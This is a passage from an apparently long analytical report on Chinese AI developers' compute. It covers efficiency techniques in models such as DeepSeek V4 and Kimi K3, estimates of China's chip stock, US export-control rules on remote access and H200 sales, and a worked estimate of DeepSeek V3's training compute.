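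Critics have also objected to how the government used the sense of emergency. Tyson Slocum of the consumer group Public Citizen told Utility Dive that he would welcome better grid equipment, but expected the Defense Production Act money to go first to gas and petroleum exports, which don't add to American electricity supply. Wayne Crews of the libertarian Competitive Enterprise Institute worried that the Energy Department would "overshadow" private construction. *The United States Needs Data Centers, and Data Centers Need Energy* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, treats the problem as one of timing, since data centers need power quickly and new plants take years. It argues that companies need temporary sources until the grid catches up.

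The usual reply is that America has to expand its grid anyway. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which monitors the grid, expects summer peak demand to grow by 224 GW, or 24%, over ten years. The equipment shortage also predates the AI boom. Joe Biden invoked the Defense Production Act for electrical transformers in June 2022, several months before ChatGPT came out.

This is a good argument for transmission lines and transformer factories, which would be useful even if AI companies needed less power than they expect. It is partly circular as an argument for 100 GW a year, because data centers account for much of the forecast growth in demand. It doesn't support loan guarantees for chips or exemptions from state law, and it doesn't settle who should pay for the new lines. In June, FERC told grid operators to keep the costs of connecting large users from shifting to other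 customers. By November, Pochelyntsev notes, data centers and household electricity bills had become an issue in the midterm elections.

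## The case that efficient engineering makes the chip shortage matter less

A third group thinks McGuire's count of chips and OpenAI's count of gigawatts both leave out how efficiently engineers use the hardware. In this view, scarcity pushed Chinese developers to get more out of each chip, so counting their chips makes them look further behind than they are.

The idea became popular in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model comparable to OpenAI's o1. Training R1's base model cost an estimated $5.576 million, not counting earlier research and experiments, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3 revived the debate in July 2026. *Another 'DeepSeek moment'* (Liu, 2026) reported that some people again saw a reason to doubt America's huge spending on data centers, though analysts still expected demand for compute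 to rise.

### Who makes the argument

Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, from early 2025, gives one of the clearest accounts of this case. The paper describes how R1 encouraged people who doubted that frontier AI requires enormous amounts of the best hardware. DeepSeek seemed to have got around export controls by building efficient models, and it charged about 4% of OpenAI's price for o1. Rhodium Group disagreed with the case because it thought that efficiency complements large amounts of compute rather than replacing them. The firm sells research to businesses and investors, so it has less at stake than most participants in this debate.

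A low price is not strong evidence of efficient engineering, because a company can sell below cost to win customers. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3, which was not a discount price.

Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) makes a cautious version of this case, arguing that limited compute "likely incentivized" many of the Chinese advances. Hugging Face runs the main website for sharing open models, and DeepSeek is the most-followed organization there, so Hugging Face benefits from interest in Chinese open models.

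Nvidia's Jensen Huang goes much further. In the April 2026 interview *Jensen Huang*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether America should sell AI chips to China. Huang replied that Anthropic had trained its Mythos model on "a fairly mundane amount of fairly mundane capacity" that was abundant in China, according to notes in *YouTube Research* (2026). He also argued that 10- to 100-fold leaps in AI performance come mainly from better algorithms, not better chips, as summarized in Web Directions' *Jensen Huang*.

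Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, and those sales are easier to defend if export restrictions achieve little. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was still defending the sales in December 2026, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose company competes with Chinese developers, opposed them (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, 2026). A critical review, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s Podcast with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, accuses Huang of trying to have it both ways because he says that Nvidia's chips are far better than Chinese ones, but also that China can manage well with more of the worse ones.

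Chinese developers also have a reason to emphasize their efficiency. Moonshot raised about $7.5 billion in 2026, and investors like to hear that a company does more with fewer resources. But Moonshot and DeepSeek publish their methods and release their models, so outsiders can check a good part of what they claim.

It is hard to establish whether scarcity caused the efficiency. American developers also pay a lot for compute and want to use less of it. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model whose developers also chose a sparse design to get more from a fixed budget, and South Korea is not under American chip controls. Export controls probably made Chinese developers work harder on efficiency improvements they would have pursued anyway.

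### Sparse models

An ordinary "dense" model uses every parameter to process each token, which is a word or piece of a word. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into blocks called experts. For each token, a small component called a router scores the experts and activates only the few with the highest scores.

Kimi K3 has 896 of these experts and uses 16 at a time. According to the abstract of its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active for each token:

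104 billion ÷ 2,800 billion = 3.7%

That is higher than 16 out of 896, or 1.8%, because some parts of the model, such as the attention layers, process every token.

Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so K3 needs about 6×10^11 operations for each token. A dense model with the same 2.8 trillion total parameters would need 27 times as many, but it would also be more capable, so the real saving is smaller. A fairer comparison would be with a smaller dense model that performs as well as K3.

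DeepSeek's recent models are slightly sparser, going by its technical reports *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active per token | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
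| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 552 billion | 16 billion | 2.9% |

Sparsity saves arithmetic in both training and serving, but it doesn't save memory. Any token may use any expert, so all 2.8 trillion parameters have to be held in fast memory. This limits how much sparsity helps Chinese developers, because export controls restrict high-bandwidth memory as well as chips.

### Fewer bits per number

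Developers can reduce the memory a model needs by storing each number less precisely. K3's parameters would take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each, but only about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. Chips that support shorter numbers also calculate faster with them. DeepSeek counts an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one, and a 4-bit operation as a quarter. Lower precision introduces rounding errors, which developers limit by training the model to work with the rounded numbers.

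Most of the 4-bit saving so far is in serving. Moonshot introduced 4-bit parameters in K3 only at the fine-tuning stage, after the long initial phase called pre-training (Kimi, 2026). DeepSeek also waited until after pre-training to introduce them in V4. On existing chips, multiplying a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one is no faster than multiplying two 8-bit numbers, so V4's 4-bit experts save memory but little computing time. DeepSeek thinks future chips could do this mixed multiplication a third more efficiently.

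### Cheaper attention

Attention is the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones. The standard version uses all the earlier tokens, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation. The model also stores results for every earlier token in a key-value cache, which fills up memory. These demands on computation and memory have grown as people use AI agents that work through hundreds of thousands of tokens.

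DeepSeek V4 compresses the past and then reads only some of it:

1. It merges the stored results for every few tokens into a single entry.
2. A small component called an indexer scores these entries for relevance to the current token.
3. The model attends only to the highest-scoring entries, plus the most recent tokens in uncompressed form.

Other layers of the model compress the past much more heavily and then read all of what remains.

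When processing a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per token and 10% of the cache that its predecessor, V3.2, needed, and V3.2 was already efficient. V4's cache is about 2% of the size of the cache in a common attention design that uses 16-bit numbers.

In V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek cut the main cache further, to about a quarter of its size in V4-Flash. The cache takes 890 bytes per token, so a million tokens fit in less than a gigabyte. DeepSeek also nearly halved the computation needed to read a prompt by letting most of its tokens skip much of the work in the second half of the network.

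Moonshot chose a different method for K3. In 69 of its 93 layers, the model keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of separate results for every token, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). The other 24 layers use full attention, so the model can still look up exact details. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next combines the two kinds of layer similarly. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that replacing Qwen3-Next's version of the running-summary layer with Moonshot's raised mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points in test models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. This is outside evidence that Moonshot's method works well, though the tests measured quality and not speed.

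DeepSeek's figures are for serving, and a million tokens is close to the best case, since attention is a much smaller part of the work on short texts. But more efficient serving also helps with training. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model generates huge numbers of attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones. Generating those attempts is the same kind of work as answering users. Any chips no longer needed for serving can also be used for research, which would help companies like Alibaba, where Lin said daily demand took up most of the compute.

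### Keeping the chips busy

A large mixture-of-experts model spreads its experts over many chips, so each token's data has to travel to the right chips and back. Utilisation falls if the chips have to wait for that data.

DeepSeek's solution for V4 is to split the experts into small groups, which it calls waves. While a chip computes one wave, the network delivers the data for the next and carries away the results of the previous one. DeepSeek tested this on Nvidia and Huawei Ascend chips, comparing it with strong versions of the software that lacked the overlap. Ordinary serving was 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast, and generating attempts for reinforcement learning was up to 1.96 times as fast.

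The calculation hides the communication completely as long as

chip speed ÷ network bandwidth ≤ operations needed ÷ bytes sent

For V4-Pro, the right-hand side is 6,144 operations per byte. A chip as fast as an H100, which performs 2×10^15 operations per second, therefore needs about 325 gigabytes per second of bandwidth. More than that would help little.

The 2022 export controls set a threshold for the bandwidth between chips, and Nvidia stayed below it by giving the A800 and H800 slower connections. A developer loses less from slow connections if its chips keep computing while they exchange data. The 2023 rules limited processing power instead, and engineers can't make up for a lack of that in the same way.

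### Fitting a model to its chip

Developers can also design a model for the hardware it will run on. Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argues in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that DeepSeek sized its model's experts for Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, and that Google's chips struggle to run the model as a result. Patel thinks that adjusting model, software and chip together can compound individual doublings into a hundredfold gain, though that would take six or seven of them.

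Moonshot made a smaller adjustment of this kind in K3. It limited how quickly the running summary in the attention layers can fade, which keeps the numbers within a range that the chip's fastest circuits can handle. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes this change and reports that K3 rewrote the low-level code for DeepSeek's sparse attention, cutting its running time by 55%. Late in development, an early version of K3 did most of Moonshot's own work on speeding up low-level code.

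DeepSeek had V3.2 ready to run on Huawei and Cambricon chips the day it was released. Work like that helps Chinese developers recover some of what they lose by using weaker chips with poorer software. American developers gain little from copying it, because they don't use those chips.

### What the savings add up to

These numbers shouldn't be multiplied together, because they have different baselines and partly overlap, and many apply only to serving. The best single figure for training is Moonshot's estimate that K3 scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, which came out a year earlier. At that rate, K3's methods need roughly 40% of the compute that K2's needed to reach the same level. The estimate covers changes to the model's design, data and training methods.

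DeepSeek's reports allow a second estimate. The base version of V4.1-Flash has knowledge, reasoning and coding abilities comparable to those of V4-Pro's base version, by DeepSeek's own evaluation. Pre-training compute grows roughly with active parameters times training tokens, and DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens and V4-Pro on 33 trillion:

(16 billion × 45 trillion) ÷ (49 billion × 33 trillion) ≈ 0.45

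DeepSeek matched its larger model about five months later with a bit less than half the arithmetic. This estimate is rough because it leaves out the arithmetic for attention and image processing. DeepSeek credits better training data for part of the improvement.

These savings are large, but far smaller than the leaps of 10 to 100 times Huang talks about or the shortage Lin described. At 2.5 times a year, a Chinese company would take two and a half years to make up for the tenfold gap at the low end of Lin's range and five years for the hundredfold gap at the high end, even if American developers made no progress.

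A deeper problem is that nearly all of the evidence compares Chinese models with earlier Chinese models. To show that counting chips overstates the Chinese handicap, it would have to show that Chinese developers get more out of a chip than American developers do. Hugging Face acknowledges that this comparison is difficult because the companies with the best closed models don't publish their designs. OpenAI and Anthropic may well have equally good methods that nobody outside has seen.

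Some of the apparent efficiency may also come from chips that nobody counted. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. A company that trained partly on smuggled chips would look more efficient than it was. Distillation can have a similar effect, because the developer of the stronger model has already done part of the work.

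### American developers can use the same methods

The main objection to the efficiency argument is that efficient methods spread to other developers. Rhodium Group predicted in early 2025 that developers outside China would adopt DeepSeek's techniques and use them to build larger models rather than to cut their compute budgets.

The clearest example is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in a paper on mathematical reasoning. In the older method of reinforcement learning, developers usually train a second model to estimate how good each answer is. With GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the developer scores each one against the group's average. This removes the need for the second model and the computing power it requires. Researchers at Meta built on the method, and Jerry Tworek, then a research lead at OpenAI, said it had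 "in a large way accelerated" reinforcement learning research at most American labs.

Copying is easy because Chinese developers publish so much. DeepSeek released the Nvidia version of its code for overlapping communication with computation, so any American company can use it. The Korean model A.X K1 uses an attention method that DeepSeek introduced. Chinese developers also borrow from American ones. DeepSeek credits OpenAI as one source of a small attention technique in V4.

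Suppose an American developer has ten times as much compute as a Chinese one. The Chinese developer then finds a way to train the same model with a third of the compute. It can now do three times as much training with the same chips, so the American lead shrinks from 10 to 1 to about 3 to 1. The lead stays smaller only until the American developer adopts the method, when it returns to 10 to 1.

Defenders of the efficiency argument can reply that the Chinese developer is still three times better off than it was. Any fixed capability gets cheaper for everyone, and many uses of AI need only a fixed capability. A company that wants a model to process invoices doesn't need a better American one. DeepSeek writes that V4.1-Flash can complete "over 95% of real-world tasks". That figure is hard to check, but the model is probably good enough for a lot of office work. DeepSeek admits that the model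 trails much larger ones on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge.

How much this reply matters depends on what export controls are for. Falling costs will eventually let Chinese developers reach any given capability, so controls can't keep it from them permanently. But shared progress in efficiency doesn't help them much in catching up with the American frontier. Huang's argument therefore works better against controls meant to block a capability than against controls meant to preserve the American lead, which is what McGuire mostly cares about.

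### Back to larger models

By August 2026 Chinese developers were putting more emphasis on scale. Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026), a Chinese analysis of three leading start-ups, reports that models passed a trillion parameters in the spring and that K3 then raised the standard to around three trillion. *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) notes that Alibaba had previewed a trillion-parameter model as early as September 2025. ByteDance was reportedly aiming for five to ten trillion.

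Moonshot explains in its technical report why it changed course. It had been getting quick gains by letting models think longer when they answered, and it concedes that these gains hid a lack of progress in pre-training. It considers this an important reason why the gap with the best American models had widened. It also argues that most open models had been stuck at around a trillion parameters, and that better fine-tuning of similar base models would bring them closer to one another but not to the frontier.

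The change is somewhat smaller than total parameter counts suggest. K3 has more than four times as many parameters as R1 but less than three times as many active ones, which determine most of the compute needed for training. Even so, K3 uses more than twice as many active parameters per token as V4-Pro. Moonshot found a way to save compute and used the savings to train a bigger model, as Rhodium Group had expected American developers to do.

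Of the other two start-ups in the Huxiu analysis, Zhipu kept the same base model for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 and put more compute into reinforcement learning. This suited its many customers in Chinese government and business, some of whom run the model on their own hardware and would struggle with a much larger one. By November, though, Zhipu was training GLM-5.5, which is about the size of K3. The other, DeepSeek, has concentrated on efficient infrastructure and is reportedly looking into designing its own chip, but it too believes that larger models will keep getting better.

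Both companies are building gigawatt-scale data centers. DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan (roughly $7 billion) in its first outside funding round and was seeking the same amount again. According to widely shared notes from a meeting with investors, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, hoped to spend the money within six months.

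## How much computing power Chinese developers can use

Chinese companies don't publish how many AI chips they have. In the spring of 2026, two writers at ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, independently estimated the total. Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips that Chinese companies have bought, smuggled in, made or rented. Nick Corvino's companion article of the same name infers the total from how much people in China use AI. Both estimates came to about 2.8 million H100e.

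Zakaria is confident that this number is right to within an order of magnitude but "would be shocked" if it were much more accurate than that.

### Adding up the chips

| Channel | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
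| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The figure for legal imports is the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report their sales. Nearly half of it comes from about 1.5 million H20s, the weakened chip that Nvidia sold to China until April 2025. An H20 has only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but it has fast memory, and Zakaria thinks it is arguably better than an H100 at serving users. The 116,000 H800s that China bought before the rules tightened in October 2023 are more useful for training, because they match the H100's arithmetic speed.

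Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the Chinese-made total, with 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 of the newer 910Cs. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, comes next with 470,000 chips, but these are so weak that they add up to only 70,500 H100e. These figures assume the chips perform as advertised, which Zakaria considers an open question.

The figure for smuggled chips is much less certain. For 2024, Zakaria uses a median estimate of 140,000 chips, with a range of 17,500 to 780,000, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. For 2025, Zakaria ran a simulation 200,000 times, each time drawing every uncertain quantity at random from a plausible range, and got a median of 312,000 H100e. That median was 30% higher than the 240,000 estimated before news broke of an alleged plot to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. Other cases that nobody has discovered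 could raise it much further.

Other estimates of smuggling vary widely. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At an assumed $30,000 per H100e, a $3 billion discrepancy would be about 100,000 H100e through this route alone. Nanos, Patel and Sherman estimate more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips, which would be around 750,000 H100s at 2 kilowatts each. Feith cited an estimate that smuggled chips make up a third of China's computing power, while Zakaria counts them as a quarter of the computing power inside the country. It is unclear how well smuggled chips work in large clusters, since Nvidia won't service them.

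Zakaria's overall range runs from the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends. The true total would be that low or that high only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If the errors are unrelated, a proper 90% range for the total would be narrower. But it would still reflect only the uncertainty that Zakaria included, which may not be the largest part for smuggled and rented chips.

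The count leaves out orders for Nvidia's H200, which were in regulatory limbo. It also makes no deduction for chips that have worn out.

### Working backward from use

Corvino's method starts with the work that Chinese AI systems do and asks how many chips it requires:

1. Serving users takes about 237,000 H100e running around the clock. This includes chatbots, business software, video generation, recommendation algorithms and surveillance.
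2. Chips that serve users are busy about 55% of the time, so the work needs 237,000 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 431,000 H100e.
3. Training takes about 298 million H100e-hours a year. A training chip works for about four months of the year at 80% utilisation, or 2,336 hours, so training needs another 128,000 H100e.
4. Together that makes about 558,000 H100e, the fewest chips that could do all the work.
5. Only about 20% of all Chinese chips are in use at any moment, so the whole stock is 558,000 ÷ 0.2 ≈ 2.8 million H100e.

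The last step divides by 20%, which multiplies the answer by five. The 20% comes from conversations and from figures that other people have proposed. Corvino considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible. At 10% the total would be 5.6 million H100e, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million.

Some of the earlier inputs are guesses too. Corvino assumes that Chinese businesses use about 40% as much AI as American ones. For the training figure, Corvino starts from the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and adds 50%, because Chinese developers have reasons to understate their compute.

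The fifth step also seems to count some idle chips twice. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of all chips that are working at a given moment, and it is low partly because training chips sit idle between runs. But the 558,000 already includes those idle chips, as well as serving chips that wait for users overnight. The number working at an average moment is closer to 271,000, with 237,000 serving users and about 34,000 training. Dividing 271,000 by 20% gives about 1.4 million H100e, half of Corvino's total.

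So the match between the two estimates only weakly confirms them. Zakaria and Corvino didn't share their numbers until they had finished, so neither adjusted an estimate to fit the other. But Corvino's plausible range is so wide that it would have overlapped with almost any reasonable count. The two totals may also cover different chips. Corvino describes the 20% as a share of the chips China has purchased, which would exclude rented ones. Without rented chips, Zakaria's count is 1.8 million.

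The most useful number in Corvino's article may be the 128,000 H100 equivalents for training, because it covers every Chinese developer, including the state and the military. xAI used about 100,000 H100 equivalents for Grok 4 alone. Corvino adds that training needs China's best chips, so the country could have plenty of capacity for serving users but too little for training.

### China's share of the world's AI compute

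Zakaria compared China's 2.8 million H100e with Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million worldwide, which puts China's share at 14%. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. They averaged about 14% each, roughly the same share as all Chinese developers combined, including the compute those developers rented.

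These totals go out of date quickly. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. In July 2026, Epoch AI found that the largest data centers had the equivalent of about 12 million H100s, or 27% of all deployed AI compute (Liang 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). That implies a world total of around 44 million H100 equivalents, more than twice the number Zakaria used.

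Epoch AI's October shares, 72% for the United States and about 10% for China, cover all compute acquired since 2022. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), the American share was even larger in the first half of 2026, at 78%. China has 18% of the world's AI chips by number, so its average chip is a little over half as powerful as the world average.

If these shares apply to the July total, the United States had about 32 million H100e and China had 4.4 million, so the American stock was roughly seven times as large. This estimate is rough because it combines two of Epoch AI's datasets. The Chinese figure is much higher than the 1.8 million that Zakaria counted inside the country. Growth probably explains part of the difference, and Zakaria's figures for several of the smaller Chinese chipmakers stop in mid-2025.

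Epoch AI's 10% covers chips located in China, while Zakaria's 14% also includes chips that Chinese companies rent elsewhere. Without the rented chips, Zakaria's count comes to 9% of the world total at the time. The two estimates are close, but Zakaria took many of the chip numbers from Epoch AI.

China's compute is also less concentrated. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the largest American site, according to *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier, 2026).

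### Official Chinese totals

The Chinese government publishes its own totals in a different unit, the petaFLOPS (10^15 operations per second). According to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, which a reader cited in a comment on Zakaria's article, the country's AI compute had reached 1,590,000 petaFLOPS by the end of 2025.

The official total's equivalent in H100e depends on whether it counts 8-bit or 16-bit operations, because an H100 performs about 2 petaFLOPS on 8-bit numbers but only about 1 on 16-bit numbers. Chinese ministries normally count 16-bit operations, which would make the total about 1.6 million H100e. If they counted 8-bit operations here, it would be about 0.8 million.

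The higher figure is close to Zakaria's 1.8 million for chips inside China, which is mildly reassuring. But an official total may well miss smuggled chips, and it wouldn't include chips in Malaysia.

The Chinese government aims to reach 9,800 exaFLOPS of computing power by 2030 (Hart 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). That would be about six times the 2025 total, or growth of 44% a year, while the world's capacity has been more than tripling every year. The target may be deliberately easy to beat. Measured at 16-bit precision, it equals about 10 million H100e, less than a quarter of what the world already had in July 2026.

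### Chips rented abroad

Rented chips are the largest channel in Zakaria's count and the hardest to measure. American cloud companies wouldn't tell Zakaria how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers, and smaller providers disclose even less. The estimate comes from another simulation, based on known projects plus an allowance for undiscovered ones.

The largest known project is a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Tencent and Alibaba also have projects in Southeast Asia. Computing equipment in Johor's data centers drew 10 megawatts in 2021 and 900 megawatts in 2025, according to Huxiu's *中国AI大迁徙* (2026), a Chinese article about the industry's search for chips abroad. Huxiu also cites an estimate that Chinese companies can use a total of about a million H100e remotely, three quarters of it in Southeast Asia. Some companies also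 rent in the Nordic countries. Moonshot has looked for chips worldwide, while DeepSeek trains its models in China.

Zakaria thinks Chinese companies probably can't use this capacity for large training runs because of latency, the delay before data arrives. A reader disagreed and thought China's limits on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

The objection about latency seems right. The chips in a training run have to exchange data with one another constantly but don't have to exchange much with an engineer in Beijing, so if they are all in one Malaysian building, the distance to China hardly matters. Chinese companies have also trained models this way. Moonshot rents chips abroad for training, and *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) describes other Chinese companies doing the same.

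Getting data to chips abroad can be awkward, but it is feasible. Huxiu describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur in March 2025, each with 15 hard drives in their suitcase. They were carrying 80 terabytes of data to a data center where their employer had rented about 300 Nvidia servers. At the usual eight chips per server, that is about 2,400 chips, a small fraction of what a frontier training run requires.

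Zakaria's conclusion does hold for the million H100e as a whole. They are spread across many sites and several countries, and many of them serve users, so no developer could combine them all into one training run.

### The November 2026 rule

Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad until recently. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, decided that the controls did not apply to companies selling cloud computing. It repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley Rein. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that nobody could legally ship to China.

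The rules were different for chips that Chinese companies owned abroad. In May 2026 BIS stated in guidance that sending advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary required a license and had since 2023, according to Quartz (2026). The guidance addressed the apparent loophole that Feith complained about. Data centers that already had such chips could keep using them until further notice, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

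The House of Representatives had also passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to restrict remote access, by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. By early November 2026 Chinese companies were expecting tighter rules. Unnamed sources told Reuters that companies were trying to reserve overseas capacity while they could, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026).

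They had about a week before the new rule took effect on November 19. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the rule's aim as preventing Chinese companies from using American chips to train advanced models. The rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center, anywhere, that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. It also requires a license if a data center that already has the chips later begins to serve such customers.

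The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which BIS calculates by multiplying a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000. Dividing 12 million by 16,000 gives the 750 H100s mentioned earlier. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS counts "linked data centers" together, so a customer can't get around the limit by dividing its work among several smaller data centers that operate as one.

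The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese customer is involved. American companies are exempt if they report what they send. Four of the five countries are in Southeast Asia, where Chinese companies do most of their renting. BIS threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

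Several parts of the rule soften its effect. BIS will consider license applications case by case. Data centers that already served Chinese companies have until about February 17, 2027, to get a license. The stated penalty for continuing without one is "future export restrictions", which matter more to operators that want to buy newer chips.

BIS also exempted commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses what a social media user sees next. ByteDance runs some of the world's largest. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a cluster is being used to recommend videos or train a language model, so the exemption could weaken the rule unless data center operators check carefully.

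As of early December, the evidence of the rule's effect is mostly plans. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing to Chinese suppliers, and Tencent may move as much as half, according to ChinaTechNews' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Chan reports that Alibaba has said the rule could affect its data center plans abroad, and Huxiu reports that lenders have frozen loans for some projects in Southeast Asia. As described earlier, Moonshot and Z.ai expect delays to their models.

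Spending more on Chinese chips doesn't by itself increase the supply. If Chinese chipmakers already sell nearly everything they can make, Tencent's orders will mostly leave fewer chips for other buyers, and smaller companies may lose out.

In the worst case for China, its developers would lose all their rented capacity. On Zakaria's numbers, that would cut their compute from 2.8 million to 1.8 million H100e, a little over a third. Their training capacity would fall by more than that, because the rented clusters include some of the most advanced chips they can use. The actual loss will probably be smaller, since some data centers will get licenses and others will ignore the rule.

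### The H200 sales

The United States loosened its policy on selling chips to China in January 2026. Until then, BIS presumed that it would deny a license to sell the H200 there. It then began reviewing applications case by case, but only for sellers that meet certain conditions, according to Baker McKenzie.

The seller has to certify that there are enough of the chips for American customers, and an independent American laboratory has to test them in the United States. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* adds that the seller must check its customers' identities and security, and give BIS a list of Chinese and certain other foreign users who would rent the chips remotely.

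These sales could change the totals more than anything else the American government has done. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same arithmetic speed, so each counts as one H100e. The three million H200s that McGuire considered would have more than doubled Zakaria's count of 2.8 million H100e.

But none had arrived by April 2026, which Feith blamed partly on the Chinese government. Hart writes that Chinese buyers avoid American chips even when licenses are available. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this is official pressure and how much is the companies' own caution. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with American rules, but the American government blocked it in April 2025. A Chinese company that builds its next data center around the H200 could reasonably worry that the American government will block that chip too.

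Refusing the H200 also did China fairly little harm while its companies could rent Blackwells in Malaysia. Under the November rule, refusing it does more harm. If Chinese companies lose most of their rented chips in February, their government will have to choose between letting them buy H200s and accepting a larger shortage until Huawei can make up the difference.

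## The clusters and training runs of Chinese frontier models

The 2.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk counted belong to many companies, and no developer can use more than a small part of them to train one model. DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 chips. Moonshot probably used about seven times as much compute to train Kimi K3, still a small amount by American standards.

Developers rarely publish the compute of a training run, but outsiders can estimate it from the model's active parameters and the number of training tokens. DeepSeek V3 is the best model to start with because DeepSeek also disclosed how many chips it used and how long the training took, which outsiders can use to check the estimate.

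### DeepSeek V3 as a worked example

Of the six or so operations that training takes per active parameter per token, two go into making a prediction and four into working out how to adjust the parameter. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

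DeepSeek also disclosed that the training took 2.788 million hours of chip time on Nvidia H800s. Those two numbers give the utilisation:

1. 2.788 million hours × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.0 × 10^10 chip-seconds.
2. 3.3 × 10^24 operations ÷ 1.0 × 10^10 chip-seconds ≈ 3.3 × 10^14 operations per second from each chip.
3. An H800 is as fast as an H100, with a peak of about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, so utilisation was about 17%.

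Strictly, the 14.8 trillion tokens belong to pre-training, which took 2.664 million of the hours, but leaving out the rest barely changes the answer.

The result looks low next to the 30% assumed earlier for Grok 4, partly because it is measured against the H800's peak speed with 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for much of V3's training but longer ones for the rest, and an H800 is half as fast with 16-bit numbers. Utilisation was about 33% of the 16-bit peak. The formula also ignores the arithmetic in attention, so the true figures are somewhat higher.

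Utilisation in this range makes DeepSeek's disclosure for V3 more believable, because hiding most of the chip-hours would have made the chips look implausibly efficient. However, the token count also comes from DeepSeek.

At 2,048 chips, pre-training took 54 days. Grok 4, released seven months later, used the equivalent of about fifty times as many chips.

### What the V3 figure leaves out

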